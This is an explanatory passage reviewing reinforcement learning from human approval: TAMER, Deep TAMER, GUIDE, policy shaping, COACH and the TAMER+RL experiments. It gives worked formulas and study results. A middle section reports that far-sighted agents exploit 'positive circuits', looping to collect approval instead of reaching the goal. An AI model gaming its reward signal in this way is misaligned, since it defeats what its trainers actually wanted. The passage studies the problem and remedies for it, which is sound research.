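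The conjecture is hard for a trainer to satisfy in a task like Mountain Car. A car starts between two steep hills and has to reach the top of one of them, but it must first rock back and forth to build up momentum. A trainer who approved only of movement towards the goal would teach the agent to push against the hill and get stuck. An agent that receives a reward of −1 for every time step can discover the rocking by itself because it adds up its rewards over the whole trip, whereas a TAMER agent relies on the trainer to know about it. Accordingly, Knox and Stone asked trainers to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route.

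### Credit for late key presses

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, and trainers judged each placement while the next piece was falling. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a trainer to judge one action before the next began, so it had to divide the credit from a trainer's key press among several earlier steps.

Knox and Stone assume a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay of x seconds. The credit for a step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

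credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the step to its start, measured backwards from the key press

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely and that no other delay occurs. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that window. If the key press arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive these credits:

| Time before the key press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
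|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The most recent step gets no credit because people can't react in under 0.2 seconds. The agent then multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results and treats the sum as a single example with the label h. Suppose the model predicts an approval of 0.4 for the step with a credit of 0.25 and 0 for the others. Its prediction for the combined example is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so a key press with a value of 1 leaves an error of 0.9. The weights then move most in the direction of the steps with the most credit.

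The calculation treats each key press as a response to a single action. Knox and Stone admitted this is sometimes wrong but expected little harm, because neighbouring steps share the credit anyway.

### Tetris: quick learning and a low ceiling

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had none in computer science. The agent chose among the legal placements for each piece, judging them by 22 features such as column heights and the number of holes. Trainers could press a key several times to give stronger feedback. Each trainer did two practice runs before the run that counted, which lasted ten games. The trainer of the best agent could choose vodka or dinner as a prize.

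By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
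| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was by far the fastest at the start, but its lead was slightly smaller than it looks in the table. Another version of the relational method reached about 42 lines by the third game, but it was rejected because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it learned. TAMER's count of three games also excludes the agents that trainers practised on.

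TAMER's bigger weakness is its limited final performance. The best method in the table eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the small, fixed-size corrections to the weights also limited performance, since some of the far better programs used the same kind of weighted sum. They also suggested that the features might be rich enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict a person's approval accurately.

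### Mountain Car: a closer contest

The 19 Mountain Car trainers each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone discarded each trainer's first agent as practice. This time they ran the competing algorithm themselves, using two versions of Sarsa(λ) with the same kind of model as the TAMER agent. They tuned one version to collect the most reward over its first 3 episodes and the other over 20, adjusting one setting at a time for fifty or more rounds. This comparison was more demanding than the one in Tetris because Sarsa(λ) was already known to do well on Mountain Car.

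On average, the TAMER agents beat the Sarsa version tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five, after which the two were about equal. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents spent less total time reaching the goal than either Sarsa version. Their performance depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Programming skill did not seem to matter. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other 15, or slightly better, though four people are too few to be sure.

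In both tasks, Knox and Stone measured success by a reward that the trainers knew but the agent never saw. They told the trainers to maximise the lines cleared in Tetris and to minimise the time to the goal in Mountain Car. The experiments therefore show that people can teach an agent a known objective by pressing two keys, without programming it. They are weaker evidence for tasks such as driving, which have no reliable score. Knox and Stone also left open what to do when a trainer can't see the behaviour, or when its results come much later.

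### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

A weighted sum of hand-picked features works poorly when the agent sees only pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves up or down, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

The agent's input was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. A few minutes of human feedback is far too little to learn from an input that large, so Warnell and colleagues first trained a network without any human help. It learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers, from which a second network could rebuild the picture. The trainer's feedback was then needed only to fit a small network that predicted approval for each of four actions from those 100 numbers.

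They also reused the feedback from each key press. The agent stored all feedback and relearned from a sample of it every ten time steps, while a new signal arrived only about every 25. They lengthened the delay window to about four seconds because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell. A delay distribution that Knox and Stone suggested in 2009, which puts most of the credit on the last second, gave worse results in a small comparison.

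Nine trainers each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. Six of the agents beat their trainer's average score, and the other three matched it. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same game, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, several such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

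The trainers could therefore recognise good bowling better than they could bowl. Approval has an advantage here over demonstrations, which show only what the demonstrator can do. But Bowling suits the method unusually well. Each ball involves only a few decisions that matter, and the pins fall within seconds, so the trainer hardly has to predict anything. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling because human training time was hard to obtain.

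### Approval that changes over time

Many studies used only a few trainers, but some used far more. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), families and groups of friends spent up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play Super Mario. The study kept data from 498 people and discarded data from 63, some of whom had simply alternated rapidly between praise and blame. *CREW* (2024) extended Deep TAMER to continuous actions and tested it with 50 trainers. It calls this the largest study of its kind so far, apparently overlooking the Super Mario experiment.

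*GUIDE* (2024) also recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms. They rated an agent continuously between −1 and 1 while it played Bowling, searched for treasure or chased a hiding opponent. Unlike TAMER, GUIDE combines these ratings with a sparse task reward. It also fits a model to the ratings and uses the model's predictions in their place once the person leaves.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reexamined the ratings from those 50 people and found that nearly identical clips from different moments had received very different scores. They think people praise an agent for exploring early on and later expect it to get results, much as Knox and Stone had predicted. Their plots can't distinguish such a shift from careless rating, but they also ran a more informative test. They compared ratings only within five-second spans, assuming that a person's standards stay about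 the same for that long. Agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on comparisons from the whole session.

Ji and Chen's method turns the ratings of ten consecutive clips into comparisons between all 45 pairs. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie, so on the scale from −1 to 1, 0.6 beats 0.2 but ties with 0.55. A reward model then learns to give higher values to the preferred clips. They trained one model per person, and in a second version they had all 50 models vote on every pair.

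With feedback from the 15 people who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests, the individual models beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results in every game. In the treasure hunt and the chase, it even beat a reward that experts had written by hand to encourage the agent to explore until it saw its target and then to get closer.

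This is one of the more direct comparisons between live human ratings and hand-written shaping, but the ratings took a lot of human time. Each person spent ten minutes on each of these two games, so the voting model for one game used 500 minutes of human attention. The comparison also included only one hand-written reward per game, and while people were present, the agents learned from the sparse task reward as well as the ratings.

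### Praise, blame and timing

People also tend to praise more than they blame. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people eight recordings each of a robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area. The robot had a plain face in four recordings and a cute one in the other four, and it succeeded in half of each set. Participants still gave the plain robot an average of 1.71 positive signals for every negative one, and the cute robot 2.65. The difference between the two faces could be chance (p = 0.061, one-sided test).

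Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this by modifying TAMER to randomly turn some praise into blame when a trainer praises too many bad actions. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, their version scored higher than ordinary TAMER, although its score was still negative after ten episodes. However, it identifies bad praise by checking it against the task reward, so it can't help in tasks where human approval is the only guide, which are the tasks for which TAMER is most useful.

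When people give feedback matters too. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot carried the crates around them. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. One group could give feedback whenever they wanted, and the other had to answer a prompt after every third crate.

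The prompted group answered more often (9.2 times on average, compared with 5.2), but 93% of its answers were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Unprompted answers were also more closely related to what people said in a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. This supports TAMER's practice of letting trainers decide when to press a key, though the prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. No robot learned from the answers, so the experiment shows which feedback was more informative but not whether it would train a better robot.

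Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 papers from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real people's feedback. They concluded that human feedback alone was not enough to produce good performance, and that developers often have to train the robot in simulation before people give it feedback.

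## What goes wrong when approval is treated as ordinary reward

Unlike TAMER, most reinforcement learning methods maximize reward over a long horizon. A designer could give such an agent human approval in place of task reward, but Knox and Stone showed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this can fail badly because people give more praise than blame.

Trainers are strongly biased toward positive feedback. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 of their own TAMER trainers and found that 45 gave more positive feedback than negative, while the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them had Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

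### Positive circuits

Suppose a trainer is teaching a delivery robot to reach a depot through one-way streets. The robot drives down three streets, and the trainer approves of each. The robot can then enter the depot, which earns one more approval and ends the episode, or turn into a fourth street that leads back to the start. The trainer disapproves of that turn. Each lap of the four streets earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = +2, and the robot can repeat it forever.

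Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total a positive circuit. Whether the robot prefers the loop to the depot depends on its discount factor. At the end of the third street, its two options have these returns:

| Discount factor γ | Enter the depot | Turn back and drive laps forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.18 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.24 |
| 1 | 1 | no upper limit |

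The trainer has judged every action correctly, and the error comes from adding up the judgements. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press the approval key 50 times as the robot entered the depot to outweigh the approval it could collect by driving laps. At γ = 1, no number of presses would be enough. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem, except that its bonuses came from a formula instead of a trainer.

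### What happened when agents looked further ahead

Knox and Stone first tested this on Mountain Car with approval models from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. They used each model as the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) and varied the discount factor, γ. After 4,000 episodes at γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, with the car never reaching the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models produced the same result. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits.

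These agents collected more predicted approval per episode than the ones that reached the goal. At γ = 1 they also drove well at first, but further training made them worse at the task even as it increased their reward. But the trainers had given their feedback to short-sighted agents and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones.

A second experiment dealt with this by having people train the far-sighted agents live. Its learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines two established methods. TAMER fits a model R̂(s,a) of the trainer's approval, and value iteration uses the model to work out the value V(s) of every state:

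V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′)V(s′)]

T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The agent has to know T in advance. The algorithm updated every state about 40 times per move, so the agent responded to new feedback within a few moves and its behaviour was close to optimal for the approval model it had at the time. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute failures to what the agent was maximising rather than to slow learning.

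Online workers used two keys to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training was fully successful if the robot reached the goal five times within 300 moves. Knox and Stone gave the success rates only in a chart, but their significance tests and group sizes imply that training was fully successful for all 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1.

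At the end of training, 35 of the 42 approval models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. All trainers gave mostly positive feedback at γ = 0, but most gave mostly negative feedback when γ was 0.99 or 1. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The agents may have caused part of this shift, since a robot that keeps looping gives its trainer more to punish. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created a positive circuit.

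A designer could prevent positive circuits by making all feedback negative, so that the agent tries to finish as soon as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every way of ending an episode is good. If the quickest way to end a drive is to crash, an agent that receives only punishment may learn to crash.

### Sending the agent back to the start

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) proposed a different remedy, which is to make the task continuing. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting reward, so from the agent's perspective the task never ends. In the delivery example, entering the depot and turning into the fourth street now both lead to the starting point. The two options differ only in their immediate feedback, +1 and −1, so the robot enters the depot at every discount factor below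 1.

Adding a positive constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so a trainer who is equally generous about everything doesn't change which policy is best. In an episodic task, the same constant favours policies that take longer to finish. Making the task continuing removes this bias, but a far-sighted agent will still choose a loop if the trainer's approval is higher per step there than on the way to the goal.

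Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with about 20 trainers per discount factor. The share of trainers who fully succeeded rose from 5 of 10 to 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9, and from 1 of 7 to 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The best result was at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 trainers succeeded. They described this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

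Looking ahead also helped some agents adapt when their usual route was blocked, a benefit that TAMER lacks. Knox and Stone blocked the cell two steps before the goal, forcing the successfully trained agents to find another route. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 9 reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ below 0.9. In another test, 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten cells off the usual route. These agents seem to have learned something about where the trainer wanted them to go, whereas a short-sighted agent learns which move the trainer likes in each cell. Some of the difference may reflect how much of the grid each agent had visited during training.

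VI-TAMER can update every state because the grid has only 30 of them. For larger problems, Knox and Stone tried a version that plans only along paths starting from the agent's current position. In the continuing grid, it took a median of 250 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise was again responsible, because unvisited cells start with a value of zero and praise gives visited cells a positive value, so the agent tends to stay where it has already been.

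A final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. When episodes ended at the goal or the pit, the limited planner did better than VI-TAMER (p = 0.037), probably because it was less able to find the positive circuits. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time and left far-sighted learning in complex tasks as an open problem.

### Reward as communication

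The trainers may not have meant their feedback as something for the agent to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two explanations of how people teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. If teachers use rewards as reinforcement, they are setting up incentives and should remove any loop that the learner could exploit. They may instead use rewards to communicate which actions are right or wrong, in which case they have no reason to check whether the learner can gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions.

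The task used a grid of nine tiles, four of them garden. A virtual dog had to walk up two tiles and right two tiles to reach the house without stepping on the garden. Teachers responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each made by a different dog.

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained a positive circuit. Some circuits passed through the garden and so included punishments. Ho and colleagues counted these only if the person had separately said that a dog would prefer that mix of rewards and punishments to nothing. One six-step circuit, which goes up the path, across, down through the garden and back to the start, earned an average of +1.20.

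This result qualifies Knox and Stone's explanation. Across all 24 moves, people punished about as much as they rewarded, with an average of −0.03, so positive circuits can arise without a general bias towards praise. They arise when people reward good steps but punish the steps back too little to cancel those rewards.

The feedback also fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn, so most of them had understood the task.

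Ho and colleagues then tested whether teachers correct the problem when they see it happen. They ran three versions of an experiment with 180 people each. Every participant taught one of six learning programs for ten short sessions. Four programs maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. One of these considered all 2,592 possible policies for the garden and used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that fitted the feedback:

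P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

In all three versions, people were more successful with the programs that used feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising dogs generally learned to stay on the path, but many then walked back to earlier tiles to collect the same rewards again instead of entering the house. The teachers kept rewarding steps along the path. When dogs sometimes moved at random, teachers even gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting their feedback. The same pattern appeared when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet.

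In simulations, all six reward-maximising programs learned the task from a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, so the task itself was not too hard for them. However, each participant saw at most 100 steps, so the experiments don't show whether people would change their approach with more practice.

### Approval as evidence that an action is right

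In 2013, Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping, which uses feedback as evidence about individual actions instead of adding up approval along a route. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as taking each signal as a label on whether the action was optimal and using the labels directly as advice about the policy.

The method assumes that each key press is correct with probability C, called the consistency, and that errors are independent of one another. Suppose an action has received p approvals and d disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of that feedback is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ᵈ. If it is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a result that depends only on the difference Δ = p − d:

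probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If C = 0.5, the trainer's feedback is random, so the probability stays at 0.5 however much feedback there is.

This method gives the delivery robot no reason to drive laps. After one disapproval, the probability that turning into the fourth street is right falls to 0.2, and after three it is below 0.02, so each lap makes the next one less likely. By contrast, a far-sighted agent that treats approval as reward gains 2 from every lap.

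The assumption that errors are independent is the weak point. The 16 people who rewarded every step onto the path would approve of a backward step each time they saw it. After five such approvals, an agent with C = 0.8 would be 99.9% sure that walking backwards was right. More feedback corrects random slips but makes the agent more confident in a consistent misunderstanding. The designer also has to choose or estimate C, and a value that is too high produces the same overconfidence with less feedback.

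With this formula, the agent learns nothing from silence, because Δ stays the same. Loftin and colleagues developed a method that learns from silence by inferring the trainer's feedback strategy. If a trainer normally punishes mistakes and says nothing about correct actions, silence suggests that the action was right. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that their algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a numeric reward.

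### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

A trainer's approval may also depend on how well the agent usually does. Suppose a robot can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10. If it has always taken the worst one, a switch to the middle route deserves praise. If it has always taken the best one, the same switch deserves blame. Reinforcement learning has a name for this difference, the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value of following the current policy from that state. Here the middle route has an advantage of +5 for the first robot and −5 for the second. (Researchers have had a similar dispute about what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour.)

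MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). An ordinary actor-critic agent has two parts. The actor holds the policy π, with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback h:

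θ ← θ + α h ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. Approval moves the parameters in that direction, and disapproval moves them in the opposite one. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Starting from θ = 0 with α = 1, one approval of a forward step raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.71.

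To test whether feedback depends on the agent's policy, MacGlashan and colleagues showed people behaviour preset to be good, average or bad. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the feedback varied with the quality of the behaviour people had seen before. The researchers also used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, several behaviours, including navigating and following. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to agents that learn from screen images in Minecraft.

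Ho and colleagues' data independently support this, but only in part. In one experiment, 41 people taught a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. Their rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 per day, as one would expect if people judge an action against what the dog usually does. But once a dog always takes the right step, that step has an advantage of zero, and people were still giving about 0.43 after seven perfect days. This leftover praise does no harm in COACH, since it only makes a correct action more likely.

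Fading praise is more of a problem for TAMER, which treats approval as a fixed property of an action. As the trainer praises the right action less, the approval TAMER predicts for it could fall below an old prediction for a worse action. COACH is more vulnerable when a trainer keeps praising a merely acceptable action, because every approval makes that action more likely and the agent tries the better alternative less and less often.

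MacGlashan and colleagues state that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, when feedback depends on the policy in the way they assume. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally with each of three kinds of feedback, which reflect the immediate reward, the correct policy or the advantage, even though COACH was designed for advantage feedback. The paper proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for each kind. A trainer who consistently approves of walking backwards would still mislead E-COACH, because the proof doesn't guarantee that the trainer's judgement is correct.

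## Adding human approval to a task reward: the TAMER+RL experiments

TAMER and COACH agents learn only from the trainer, so they have no way to detect the trainer's mistakes. Many tasks have a reliable task reward that could correct these mistakes, but agents learn from it slowly. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, treated the two signals as complementary. Human approval carries a lot of information, since a single key press can separate a good move from a bad one, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The task reward is often sparse and so carries little information, but it is correct by definition because it determines which behaviour is optimal.

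Knox and Stone hoped TAMER+RL would combine TAMER's quick start with the often higher final performance of agents that learn from the task reward. The task reward still defines success, and the trainer's approval only guides the agent towards it.

### Eight ways to use an approval model

In the 2010 experiments, the trainer had finished giving feedback before Sarsa(λ) began learning, so the approval model, Ĥ(s,a), was fixed. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of using this model to help Sarsa(λ). They numbered the methods at first and later named the four that worked best: reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing.

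| What changes | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + wĤ(s,a) |
| Reward | Potential-based shaping | R′(sₜ,a) = R(sₜ,a) + c[φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)], with φ(s) = max over a of Ĥ(s,a) |
| Q-function | Extra feature | f′ = the features f with Ĥ(s,a) appended |
| Q-function | Initial values | Q(s,a) ≈ cĤ(s,a) before learning starts |
| Q-function and choice of action | Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + cĤ(s,a), for choices and updates |
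| Choice of action | Extra action | A′ = A plus an action meaning "do what Ĥ favours" |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | a = the action with the highest Q(s,a) + wĤ(s,a) |
| Choice of action | Control sharing | with probability p, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a); otherwise Sarsa(λ) chooses |

The number c is fixed, while w and p shrink by 2% after each episode, falling to about 13% of their starting values after 100 episodes. Control sharing starts with p = 1, so the approval model makes every choice in the first episode.

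Q augmentation and the initial-values method would be almost the same if the agent stored its Q-values in a table, just as a potential over actions has the same effect as setting initial Q-values. They differ in practice because Mountain Car has too many states for a table, so the agent estimates Q-values from a weighted sum of features. This sum can only approximate Ĥ.

### Which methods beat both parents

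Knox and Stone tested the methods on Mountain Car, where the task reward is −1 for each time step until the car reaches the goal. They used two of the approval models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. One was typical, with an agent whose total task reward was near the middle of the group, and the other was the best.

They also tested Sarsa(λ) with two sets of initial Q-values and tuned its settings separately for each. The optimistic version started at 0, which is higher than any real trip can score. The pessimistic version started at about −120, since a good policy reaches the goal in roughly 120 steps or fewer. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and Knox and Stone averaged at least 30 runs per method. For methods with an adjustable parameter, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the best result.

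A combination succeeded if it beat two baselines, Sarsa(λ) alone and a TAMER agent that only followed Ĥ. Knox and Stone measured total reward over the run and average reward over the last 100 episodes. Reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing beat both baselines on both measures when they used the typical trainer's model and pessimistic starting values. With the best trainer's model, all four still had a higher final average than the TAMER agent, but only action biasing and control sharing also had a higher total. Action biasing had the highest total with both models.

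When Knox and Stone trained Sarsa(λ) for 1,000 episodes, almost all of the combinations that had outperformed it after 500 episodes were still ahead.

The extra feature made learning worse than Sarsa(λ) alone, probably because a change to that feature's weight shifts the Q-values of all states and actions. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse with the typical one. Knox and Stone suspected that the settings they had kept from Sarsa(λ) alone were no longer suitable once a method altered the agent's model before learning began.

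### Why the potential-based version did little

Potential-based shaping had the least influence of the eight methods. It uses the highest approval among a state's actions as that state's potential, so it discards the trainer's approval of the other actions. If a trainer gives an approval of 1 for every forward step in the four-cell corridor, every cell has a potential of 1, and moving between cells earns no bonus in either direction.

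Knox and Stone concluded that approval mostly conveys which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. They added that trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better. They had no firm guarantee of policy invariance on this task, because some Mountain Car policies never reach the goal, which violates a condition of the shaping theorem.

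### Why optimistic starting values interfered

Sarsa(λ) alone learned better with optimistic initial Q-values (0), but almost every combination with Ĥ did better with pessimistic ones (−120). When Q-values start at 0, every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected. If Ĥ steers the car towards a good action, that action's Q-value falls while the Q-values of untried actions stay at 0, so the agent has to try the actions the trainer advised against before it can learn that they are worse. When Q-values start at −120, following good advice raises the Q-value of the advised action. A designer who adds human guidance to a working agent may therefore have to change how that agent explores.

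### A second task and a range of weights

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the experiment with the four successful methods and added the Cart Pole task. The agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays close enough to vertical. One of the researchers trained the approval model for this task.

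Action biasing and control sharing beat both TAMER alone and reinforcement learning alone on both measures in both tasks. Q augmentation also beat them on Cart Pole, but collected significantly less reward than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even with the best weight that Knox and Stone tried.

The 2010 results depended on choosing a good weight by trial and error. In 2012, Knox and Stone also examined the effect of a poorly chosen weight, now called β. They compared how each method performed at its worst β, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any single value worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

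Knox and Stone found that methods performed better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected the Q-value update. Q augmentation affects both, and its performance fell in between. It is also nearly equivalent to Wiewiora and colleagues' potentials over actions.

The result is evidence against the usual approach at the time. Knox and Stone noted that researchers who discussed combining human reward with reinforcement learning mostly suggested reward shaping. Thomaz and Breazeal, for example, had added the trainer's signal to the task reward of an agent in a virtual kitchen. According to Bahrpeyma, the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

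Only action biasing has evidence from a third task. According to Knox and Stone, Sridharan found in 2011 that it also improved learning in keepaway, a simulated football exercise. He set the weight according to how often the approval model and the learned Q-values agreed on the best action.

### One choice under reward shaping and action biasing

Suppose the Mountain Car agent is at the bottom of the valley and should back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. Its early Q-values slightly favour pushing forward, which is wrong, but the approval model favours backing up. With a weight of 10, action biasing compares these sums:

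| | Back up | Push forward |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) | −120 | −118 |
| Ĥ(s,a) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Q(s,a) + 10Ĥ(s,a) | −110 | −123 |

The agent backs up, then updates its Q-value from the task reward of −1 alone, so the trainer's advice does not distort its estimate of how long the trip takes. If the advice had been wrong, a large enough gap between the Q-values would have outweighed it.

Under reward shaping, the agent still compares −120 for backing up with −118 for pushing forward, so it pushes forward. It receives the shaped reward of −1 + 10 × (−0.5) = −6 only after acting. If the Q-value of its next action is −117, the update target is −6 − 117 = −123. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value of pushing forward moves a tenth of the way from −118 to −123, to −118.5, which is still higher than −120. If nothing else changes, a greedy agent makes the same mistake five times before it tries backing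 up.

Reward shaping can also bring back the positive-circuit problem. With a weight of 10, each step with an approval of 1 gives a reward of 9 instead of −1, so a slower route can have a higher total reward. The shrinking weight eventually removes this incentive, but at 2% per episode, the approval bonus takes about 114 episodes to fall below the step penalty of 1.

### Training while the agent learns

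In the experiments so far, the trainer had left before Sarsa(λ) started. But trainers may want to step in when they see an agent struggling. If the weight simply shrinks over time, a trainer who arrives late would have almost no influence.

Knox and Stone therefore made the weight depend on where the trainer has recently been active. The agent describes its situation by a set of features with values between 0 and 1, and it keeps a trace eᵢ for each feature fᵢ. While the trainer is training the agent, every step raises the traces of the active features, up to a limit of 1:

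eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ)

When nobody is training, all traces decay gradually. The weight is the average of the traces, counting each feature in proportion to its current value, times a constant C:

β = C × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …)/(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose two features have values of 0.8 and 0.2 in some state. After three training steps there, their traces are 0.48 and 0.12. With C = 100, the weight in that state is 100 × (0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.12) = 40.8. In a less similar state, with values of 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 15.6. In a state that shares no active features with the first, it is 0, so the agent relies only on what it has learned from the task reward.

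The strongest evidence about simultaneous training comes from an earlier test with a similar trace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) compared action biasing with reward shaping in 120 training sessions of 500 episodes each. Two of the researchers acted as trainers and gave feedback for ten episodes, starting either immediately or after the agent had practised alone for 20 or 60 episodes.

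Action biasing performed significantly better than Sarsa(λ) at all three starting times. However, the trained agents happened to get slightly better starting positions, and correcting for this made the advantage over optimistic Sarsa(λ) unclear for the latest starting time. Reward shaping also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer stopped and took about 100 episodes to recover.

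Knox and colleagues attributed the collapse to the way Q-values spread from state to state. With reward shaping, the agent in effect learns the sum of two quantities:

Q(s,a) = expected discounted sum of task reward + expected discounted sum of approval

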